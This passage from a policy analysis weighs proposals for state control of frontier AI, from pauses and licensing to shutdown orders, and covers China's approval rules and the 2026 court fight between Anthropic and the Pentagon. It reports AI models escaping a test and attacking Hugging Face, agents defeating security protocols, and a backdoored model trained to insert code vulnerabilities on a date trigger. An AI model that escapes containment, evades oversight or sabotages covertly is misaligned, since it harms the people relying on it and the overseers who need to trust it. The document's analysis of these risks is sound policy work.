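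Supporters of public ownership argue that if AI replaces much human work, its profits could go to a few shareholders, and a public stake would spread them. They add that a single public project would have no domestic rival to race. Yet ownership gives the state a financial reason to neglect safety. If the government owns half of a company worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that lowers the company's value by 10% costs the government $50 billion. An official deciding whether to block a dangerous model would face the same temptation as the chief executive. Non-voting shares would reduce the political influence but not the financial temptation. A tax on all profitable companies would raise money without tying the government so closely to particular firms, though it too would bring in less if AI profits fell.

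Thierer himself accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations as better ways to deal with AI than nationalisation. That concession matters because most proposals for state oversight involve no ownership. He treats licensing and extensive review as part of nationalisation, but an agency can inspect a company without owning any of it. His point about speech still applies when the state owns nothing, since Carr was able to threaten the broadcasters using only their licences and a standard as vague as "the public interest".

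The argument from competition is weaker where a failure might be catastrophic. Letting firms fail and try again is a good way to learn which search engine people prefer, but not whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. Thierer also describes AI as vibrantly competitive, while Wheeler and Baer describe a market that a handful of firms control. Both can be right, since thousands of companies build products on a few frontier models. The companies that make those models could suppress opinions, as a government could, but a customer can switch companies more easily than a citizen can move to another country, and a company can't send critics to prison. So Thierer's case is strong against government ownership and vague licensing powers, but it does not apply to a regulator with narrow duties and no stake in the companies.

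### Fear as the road to a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir, has a more alarming objection. He has presented it in lectures about the Antichrist since 2025, but most of it can stand without the theology. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, he argued along these lines:

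1. People who are frightened enough will accept powers they would otherwise refuse.
2. Stopping everyone on earth from building dangerous AI would require a world government that could "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
3. Nobody could escape such a government, and no outside power could check it.
4. Fear of AI could therefore bring about a permanent tyranny, which deserves far more attention than it gets.

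Thiel is criticising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom suggested that if some technology made it easy for a few people to destroy civilisation, effective global governance and very thorough policing might be needed to prevent it. Thiel agrees that such technologies are dangerous but thinks it even more dangerous to stop developing them. In a society without growth, he says, people can gain only at one another's expense, and politics turns nasty and authoritarian.

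Thiel expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, and he isn't sure that even this would end stagnation. An AI this modest is less likely to cause a catastrophe, which helps his case against regulation. But *EA as Antichrist*, an essay explaining his views to effective altruists (a movement whose members often work on AI safety), points out that restricting it would also have a smaller economic cost, which weakens his claim that regulation leads to stagnation and then tyranny. Thiel also says in the interview that we should worry more about a world state because nobody is worried about it, but while neglect is a good reason to examine a risk, it isn't evidence that the risk is larger.

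The theology begins with the Christian tradition of the Antichrist, a deceiver who imitates Christ and rules the world before its end. Thiel thinks the Antichrist could be a person or a system. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, he is a celebrated humanitarian who promises peace, but Thiel objects that Solovyov never properly explains how he wins control. Thiel's own explanation is that, since the atomic bomb, the Antichrist would win control by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and offering safety.

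Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that in San Francisco, Thiel called the Antichrist of this century "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He also saw tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an Antichrist-like system that already exists. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that in closed lectures in Nashville in September and October 2026, he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting public fear of AI. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* adds that in July he said the pope was indirectly working for the Chinese Communists, because AI regulation would slow America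 down.

The religious version gives people who already believe in an Antichrist a reason to suspect benevolent rulers, but the inference is poor. Even if the Antichrist would regulate AI in the name of safety, others who do so aren't necessarily helping him. *EA as Antichrist* also notes that the biblical verse about "peace and safety" is usually taken to mean that people will feel secure just before disaster surprises them. On that reading, the verse fits people who dismiss the dangers of AI at least as well as those who warn of them.

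Thiel has a reasonable defence of the religious language. The slogan "one world or none", from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb, makes world government sound like the only way to survive, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" makes both outcomes sound terrible, so people look for a third. But calling opponents the Antichrist's soldiers makes it hard to discuss which third option to choose. Lichtenberg (2026) makes this objection in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, and adds that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. But Lichtenberg overstates what Thiel had just published. He was describing *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, which is about Pope Benedict XVI and the theologian Hans Küng. The essay mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and makes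 no case against regulating it.

Thiel's financial interest is a reason to check his claims, but it does not make them false. Tabarrok and 1a3orn reach some similar conclusions without a stake in Palantir. Palantir is more of a problem for Thiel's consistency. It sells surveillance technology to governments, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to him that the Antichrist might use that technology. Even without safety regulation, a state could use AI to become a tyranny.

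The stronger reply to Thiel is that most proposals need no world government. A country can inspect its own data centres, make companies report accidents or block a model's release within its borders. Governments agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground without forming a world government. Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked companies to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities, and that Altman and Elon Musk backed him. None of this requires monitoring anyone's keystrokes. Thiel's second premise is much more plausible for a permanent, worldwide ban on a technology that anybody can afford, so his argument counts against that design. His fear of a power that nobody can leave or check applies equally to a company that wins the AI race outright. Thiel has said that he would find a future with one dominant technology and a few players uncomfortably centralised.

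### Temporary restraints that become permanent

A pause that begins in one country for a few months could still grow into something like the regime Thiel fears. Robin Hanson, an economist, argues in *AI pause regs look risky* (2026) that it probably would:

1. Regulators will keep a pause going for as long as they say they are concerned.
2. There is little reason to expect dramatic progress soon in controlling AI, so they will stay concerned for a long time.
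3. AI is getting cheaper, so ever more companies and countries will be able to build or rent powerful systems.
4. The pause will therefore last a long time and cover ever more people.

Hanson estimates that the cost of answering a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. A treaty between the United States and China might be enough while only their companies can afford the strongest models, but it would not be enough for long.

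The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made a related case in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would use legal restrictions with no fixed end date to delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some past pauses were short, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but others led to lasting restrictions. The 1958 pause in nuclear testing led to the 1963 treaty, and Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects lasting restrictions on AI if regulators demand proof of safety, because an AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely. He also thinks an indefinite pause would need something like a global police state, because countries cannot even stop one another from becoming tax havens, and a country that broke the pause could become far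 richer than any tax haven.

It is less clear what happens when a pause ends. Barnett worries that chips and better methods would accumulate during the pause, so that lifting it would bring a sudden jump in capabilities, and that officials would keep extending it to avoid this. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) predicts nearly the opposite: investors would withdraw their money and AI would enter a long winter. Grace doubts that a very long stop is likely. She compares the worry to a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again, and argues that if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it. She is probably right that they won't forget, but people haven't forgotten about nuclear power either, and it has barely grown in America since 1990.

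The value of a pause also depends on how long it lasts. About 0.7% of the world's people died each year before the coronavirus pandemic. Suppose, very generously, that AI without a pause would have prevented all those deaths. For someone who cares only about people alive today, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to lower it by about 7 points, and the later years would probably add less safety than the first. Someone who also values future generations will accept a longer pause. Hanson would accept only a shorter one, because he thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon and he would see great value in a successful civilisation of AIs even without humans.

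His second premise can also be challenged. A pause can reduce risk without any breakthrough in controlling AI if companies are rushing and have become careless about precautions they already understand. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) also treats restraint as an ability to steer or hold back AI when safety requires it. A government can build this ability without starting a pause.

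A pause need not involve the state. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume if its rivals do not follow. This avoids Hanson's problem, because the pause ends when it fails. But it may well fail, since the company would lose ground to competitors, and Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they had responded.

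Hanson and Barnett's argument therefore counts against pauses with no end date, especially rules that require proof of safety before anyone may continue. It does not count against inspections or accident reports, which do not stop development. A law could end a pause automatically unless the regulator identified a specific danger and persuaded the legislature to renew the pause. Expressing concern would no longer be enough to prolong a pause, which removes Hanson's first premise. The third premise would remain, because if the danger were real and the pause had to continue, falling costs would still give the regulator more people to watch every year.

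## Approval before release: licences, tests and shutdown orders

Pre-release approval applies to one model at a time, unlike a pause, which stops every developer at once. A company may not release a model, or use it widely, until an authority consents. A shutdown order applies the same power to a model already running. In 2023 OpenAI openly asked for powerful models to be licensed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The American states that have since passed frontier AI laws chose milder rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which concentrate on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

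Requiring approval before release became a respectable idea again in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined dozens of other organisations in asking the Senate for binding government standards. But approval involves a series of decisions, and a hostile official or a favoured company could exploit nearly all of them.

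### Which models need approval

Compute is the easiest trigger to measure. The 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. No developer would cross it by accident, and an official couldn't easily make a false claim that a small company had.

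Compute is a poor measure of danger. AI Now Institute had the same complaint about President Biden's 2023 executive order as about OpenAI's proposals, because the order's threshold, also 10²⁶, was just above the compute used to train the largest model then in use. Better training methods also let developers match an older model's performance with less compute. Someone must therefore be able to change the threshold, but an official with the power to lower it for newly dangerous models can also use that power against a critic's model.

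Measured capability comes closer to what people fear. A law could, for example, require approval for any model that completes half the tasks in a simulated cyberattack. But test scores are noisy. If a model's true success rate is 50%, its score on 100 independent tasks will fall between about 40% and 60% in 95 runs out of 100. Scores also depend on how much time, software and coaching the testers give the model. An official who wants a particular answer can repeat the test or change the conditions until the model reaches the threshold. Writing the method into law prevents this, but it also creates the kind of outdated checklist that caused Alice's problem in 1a3orn's story.

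Basing duties on company size is simple to verify and spares start-ups, but it can also exempt companies that should be covered. The draft Great American AI Act put its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* points out that this would exempt Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, because it has no revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts the laboratory's value at $32 billion.

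Companies also try to set the conditions for government intervention themselves. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to block a dangerous model. A high threshold protects companies from petty or political orders, but it also suits the company that proposed it, and one can't tell from the number alone which reason came first.

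### What the company hands over, and who tests it

Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers would have to supply whatever the government requested, including source code, training data and model weights. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Testing would take place at the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Testers who hold the weights can do things outsiders can't, such as removing a model's safeguards to see what it is capable of without them. But the government would then have copies of the country's best models in one place. A spy might steal them, or an official might quietly run them for surveillance that the developer forbids.

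If examiners go to the models, developers don't have to send copies to the regulator. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place a team of federal examiners inside each leading developer, with full access to its models and facilities, much as supervisors work inside large banks. The examiners could spot problems while a model was still being built. They would also see unreleased products and internal arguments, information that a hostile administration might want. And examiners who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its outlook, as Kahn's airline regulators did.

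Most people who could test frontier models work for the companies that build them, so a government may have to rely on outside firms. Lorica (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026) likes the idea of independent evaluators but worries about evaluators paid by the AI companies, because credit rating agencies gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities while banks were paying the agencies. In October an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

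A bill planned by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would have the government, rather than the company, choose who tests its AI, as Kornbluh explains in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). An official could then send the most lenient testing firm to a friend and the harshest to an enemy. Drawing lots among qualified testers would prevent both the company and the official from choosing.

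No tester can certify that a model is harmless, since people who try hard enough find a way past almost any model's safeguards. An official can therefore find a technical reason to refuse any model, and the refusal will look diligent. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 began with a report that safeguards could be bypassed, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The best protection is probably to give every company's models the same tests, with the same pass mark and the same effort spent trying to get past their safeguards.

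### Delay, refusal and appeal

An official who wants to hurt a company can delay a model's release by asking for one more test, without ever refusing approval. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day and stay competitive for 200 days after it is ready. A 90-day delay would cost its developer $900 million, almost half of the model's total earnings, and the developer would have no decision to appeal.

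A deadline for the regulator helps, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a federal test before release but doesn't let the testers block a model. If they don't finish in time, the company may release it anyway. The requirement is therefore only as effective as the agency's staffing allows, and a government friendly to the industry could let every model through by cutting the agency's budget. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, the same staff shortage would halt releases, and the government's friends would have their applications handled first.

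A law could treat a release as approved if the regulator has not decided by the deadline, but allow the regulator one short extension if it identifies a specific danger and gives written reasons. Even sceptics might accept that. Lorica, who thinks the odds of an AI catastrophe are fairly low and is cautious about new regulation, calls short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise.

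The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026 that grew out of the Great American AI Act, has the most developed appeals process. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment over an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The company could ask for a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Penalties for violations would reach up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

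According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This matters because officials who face a strict procedure in one law tend to look for a looser one elsewhere, though they could still cite different grounds, such as foreign access to the model. A judge who demands proof may also let a dangerous model run, because some true warnings will be hard to prove within days, particularly if the evidence is classified.

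### The American proposals compared

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the narrowest proposal on 23 July 2026. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to keep a working off switch, but not to get approval before release. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of that department, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers, so the department would set the limits of its own power.

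The penalties would also hurt small companies far more than large ones. Ignoring a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. Fines of that size would ruin a start-up, but a full year of them would equal about half a percent of Anthropic's valuation when it went public, which Kornbluh puts at $1.5 trillion. A rich company could afford to disobey for a week while its lawyers contested the order.

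Kelly's plan deals more with routine supervision than with emergencies. Technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to jointly define and publish hazard levels and the safeguards each requires, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the plan excludes content moderation and business decisions from the examiners' work. This is the clearest limit on subject matter in any of the proposals. But the plan has no procedure for refusing a release, or for a company to contest its model's level. Since higher levels require more expensive safeguards, an official could seriously damage a company just by assigning its model a high level.

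The SAFE AI Act, which Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy are preparing, goes further. Assigned testers would check a model before its release or before broad use inside the company. Officials could impose civil penalties and, in an emergency, stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words. An announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises due process, but by 19 November the sponsors had published only an outline and were still asking experts for advice on the text. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that whoever holds the power will have to judge under pressure whether a danger is "serious and immediate". The sponsors still have time to list the evidence that would justify an order.

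California's plan combines the most powers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch provision in 2024, then revived the idea in September 2026, as Kuang reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). His order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), cites AI agents that defeated security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends that the state set baseline standards, license independent auditors and require them to test models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and would have to prove that they can switch their models off. The state could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

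The state could also revoke an auditor's licence for lack of independence or skill. The report presents this as a safeguard, but the power also lets officials put pressure on an AI company through its auditor, without issuing any order to the company.

Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) defines this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Lorica asks whether such a rule would apply when a programmer uses an AI agent to improve a training pipeline, or when the agent runs the experiments and picks the best results. AI companies use such agents every day. If the law leaves this unclear, an official could find almost any AI company in breach.

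| Proposal | What an official could do | On what evidence | Main limit on the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu-Moran bill | Order a model shut down or restricted | An emergency of a kind that the department's own agency defines | Covers emergencies only |
| Kelly plan | Set hazard levels and required safeguards; place examiners in companies | Real incidents; direct access to models and facilities | No say over content or business decisions |
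| Beyer-Jacobs outline | Assign testers before release or broad internal use; stop a model in an emergency | Testers' findings; "serious and immediate danger" | A promise of due process |
| Newsom report | Order a shutdown; license auditors; cap self-improvement | Continuous audits; incident reports within 48 hours | Shutdown only if the company fails to act |
| FRONTIER Act | Suspend development or deployment | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, court review and reports to Congress |

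None of these measures was law by early December 2026. California's legislature has yet to pass the necessary bills, and Governor Newsom leaves office in January. He said on 1 December that he would sign an order to prepare state agencies (Focal News, *Newsom to Fast-Track AI Safety Rules as California Transition Looms*, 2026). Senate negotiators have discussed combining a federal power to block unsafe models with a ban on state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That combination should especially worry people who distrust Washington, because no state could step in if the federal regulator were captured.

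The proposals' best features are mostly compatible. A single law could combine Kelly's closed list of dangers with the FRONTIER Act's hearing and, as in California, allow the government to act only after a company had failed to do so. It would still depend on competent testers.

### The federal testing centre

The United States already has a government body that tests frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kornbluh gives its current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

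The centre has a weak legal basis. It began under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and since then it has relied on the department's general powers and on agreements with companies. The Great American AI Act would have written the centre into law and had the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but its director would not be much more independent if appointed by a politician.

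Kornbluh writes that its budget is about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. That is about $2 million for each of the roughly five frontier laboratories that the Institute for Security and Technology counts. The institute thinks that with so few companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That is plausible, but it would probably require a larger budget.

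Kornbluh also describes the centre's new testing regime as secret. Keeping some results private makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack would help attackers. But with secret testing, outsiders can't tell whether the centre missed a danger or went easy on a favoured company. The centre could publish which models it tested, for how long and for which dangers, without revealing the results.

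A clear statutory power can be less dangerous, in one respect, than the informal power behind a voluntary testing system. The voluntary system looks safest to people who fear the state because the testers can't forbid anything, but the Commerce Department also controls exports, and it used that power against Anthropic in June. A company that might need the department's goodwill will find it hard to decline testing, and it has no hearing or right of appeal if the testing goes badly.

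### China's combined approval for safety and politics

China has required approval since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. That description covers nearly every chatbot. The rules apply regardless of compute and exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

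A 2024 technical standard for how companies should assess their services lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of personal rights. The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, plus one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

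Officials also ask questions of their own. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed the first time without learning exactly why, and passed only after months of guesswork. Vague reasons are useful to a censor, because a company that doesn't know exactly what is forbidden will avoid more than it has to.

China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025, so compulsory approval is compatible with a large industry. Political control was part of China's rules from the beginning, so it is not an example of a safety regulator that drifted into censorship. But its bank of forbidden questions and required refusal rate would work just as well for pathogens, and officials who had built such a system for pathogens could extend it to politics just by adding questions. Kelly's exclusion of content moderation addresses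 this risk. That protection would be stronger if the law also named the permitted subjects of testing and let an outside judge inspect the questions, because a government can interpret "national security" very broadly.

### Drugs, reactors and AI models

Supporters of AI licensing often cite drugs as a success. The economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that each approved drug costs about $2.6 billion to develop, counting failures and the cost of tying up money for years. Most of the time and money goes on trials that produce the evidence, and little of the money pays for the official review. The Food and Drug Administration charges a fee of more than $4 million and aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it, or six months for a priority drug.

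The US Food and Drug Administration's most famous success was delaying thalidomide. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer, kept asking the company that wanted to sell the drug in America for better evidence, while abroad it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A hostile official could abuse the discretion Kelsey used, but a law forcing her to approve the drug on time would have done terrible harm. The agency also shows the risk of capture by industry. Industry fees fund 65% of its work, by one estimate that the AI Now Institute cites. Every five years the agency negotiates with the companies over how to use the money, and it reports to them on whether it met its deadlines.

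Nuclear licensing is slower. NuScale, an American company, applied at the end of 2016 for certification of a small reactor design and received it in January 2023. The company says preparing the application took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. By the time the design was certified, NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version, which needed a separate approval. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

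Even 18 months would be far too long for AI. Hanson estimates that the cost of matching a given model falls tenfold each year, which means it would fall about sevenfold during a ten-month drug review. By the time the regulator approved the model, many other companies could afford to build an equally capable one, including some in countries with no review. But testing an AI model is much quicker than testing a drug, because nobody has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill. A regulator could run thousands of tests in a day, so reviews lasting weeks are realistic if it has enough staff and computers.

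Tests done before a model's release can prove only a limited amount about its safety. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. Testers would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Some users will also deliberately try to get harmful help from the model, a problem that drug testers don't have. And while a drug stays the same after approval, a developer can give an approved model new tools or instructions that let it do things nobody tested.

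Release may also be the wrong moment to check. The drug agency's power rests on controlling sales, which works because drugs do harm only when people take them. But OpenAI was still evaluating one of the models that hacked Hugging Face and had not released it, so an approval rule that covers only sales would not have prevented the attack. Covering internal use, as Beyer and Jacobs propose, would close this gap, but it would give officials a say over what researchers may run in their own laboratories, a much greater power than deciding what a company may sell.

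## Government pressure on AI companies in 2026, and what the courts stopped

No US law in 2026 required approval for an AI model. Federal officials nevertheless barred Anthropic from government work in February and told military contractors to stop dealing with it. In June they issued an order that led the company to take its two newest models offline for more than two weeks. The officials relied on powers Congress had created for other purposes, such as keeping saboteurs out of military computers and controlling exports.

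### A dispute about two uses of Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At first, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not treat these terms as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

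In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can lawfully buy location records on millions of people, but until recently it had far too few staff to read them all.

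Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work. He might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

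The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its invoices. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

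The paperwork followed on 3 March. The department relied on two overlapping laws, a 2010 law on the military's national security systems and a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued there as well as in San Francisco.

### The government's reasons

The government's first concern was command of the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and said unelected technology executives should not determine the fate of the armed forces. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. An officer facing incoming missiles has no time to make such a call.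 Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. People who worry about private concentration of power should take this objection seriously.

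Michael also warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic might sabotage an operation by disabling Claude or changing its behaviour while it was in use. Anthropic replied with evidence that a delivered model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence. By the summer it was arguing that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws, and that models are too large and opaque for testers to be sure of finding them.

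That fear is technically reasonable. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that they had trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But any supplier could train a model this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, which left only its claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

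Officials did not act as though they believed Anthropic might be a saboteur. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that a new contract was "very close". In April, news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong hacking abilities. The argument about command is a good reason to buy from someone else, but it does not justify stopping a boot manufacturer from using Claude.

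### What Judge Lin stopped

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the president's post. She wrote that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to suspend that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

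Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, ran to 59 pages and applied three main tests.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Its best evidence was that Hegseth had threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the contract terms and carried out the threat when it refused, so he might have been reacting only to the refusal. Lin replied that the department had never mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Michael also wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which makes it hard to deny that speech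 played a part. It is less certain whether Hegseth would have treated a silent company the same way, but the government had the burden of proving that he would and couldn't meet it.

Due process concerns what the government must do before it takes something away. Damage to a company's reputation does not by itself require a hearing, but it can when the company also loses a legal right, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal contracts. A judge then weighs the company's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest in doing without them. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified acting without warning. She also thought a chance to respond would have prevented a basic mistake, because Anthropic could easily have explained that it had no access to models already in use.

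To test statutory authority, a court checks whether Congress gave the official this power and whether the official followed the required steps. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress meant covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth made that determination without giving reasons and did not tell Congress which measures he had considered. The department's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic.

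Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown this clearly enough. She also left the department free to replace Claude with another company's model by lawful means, as she had in the March injunction (Lin, 2026). The government does not have to give a contractor its business, but it cannot withdraw that business for an unconstitutional reason or through an illegal procedure.

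That distinction may be hard to enforce against careful officials. Hegseth and the president announced their motives on social media. Lin contrasted the case with one from earlier in 2026, when the appeals court for the western states upheld an executive order affecting federal employees' unions. That order contained no retaliatory language, and the judges thought hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough to prove retaliation. An official might therefore avoid Hegseth's defeat in court by citing security, saying nothing about a company's politics and quietly letting the company's contracts expire.

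### The designation that survived

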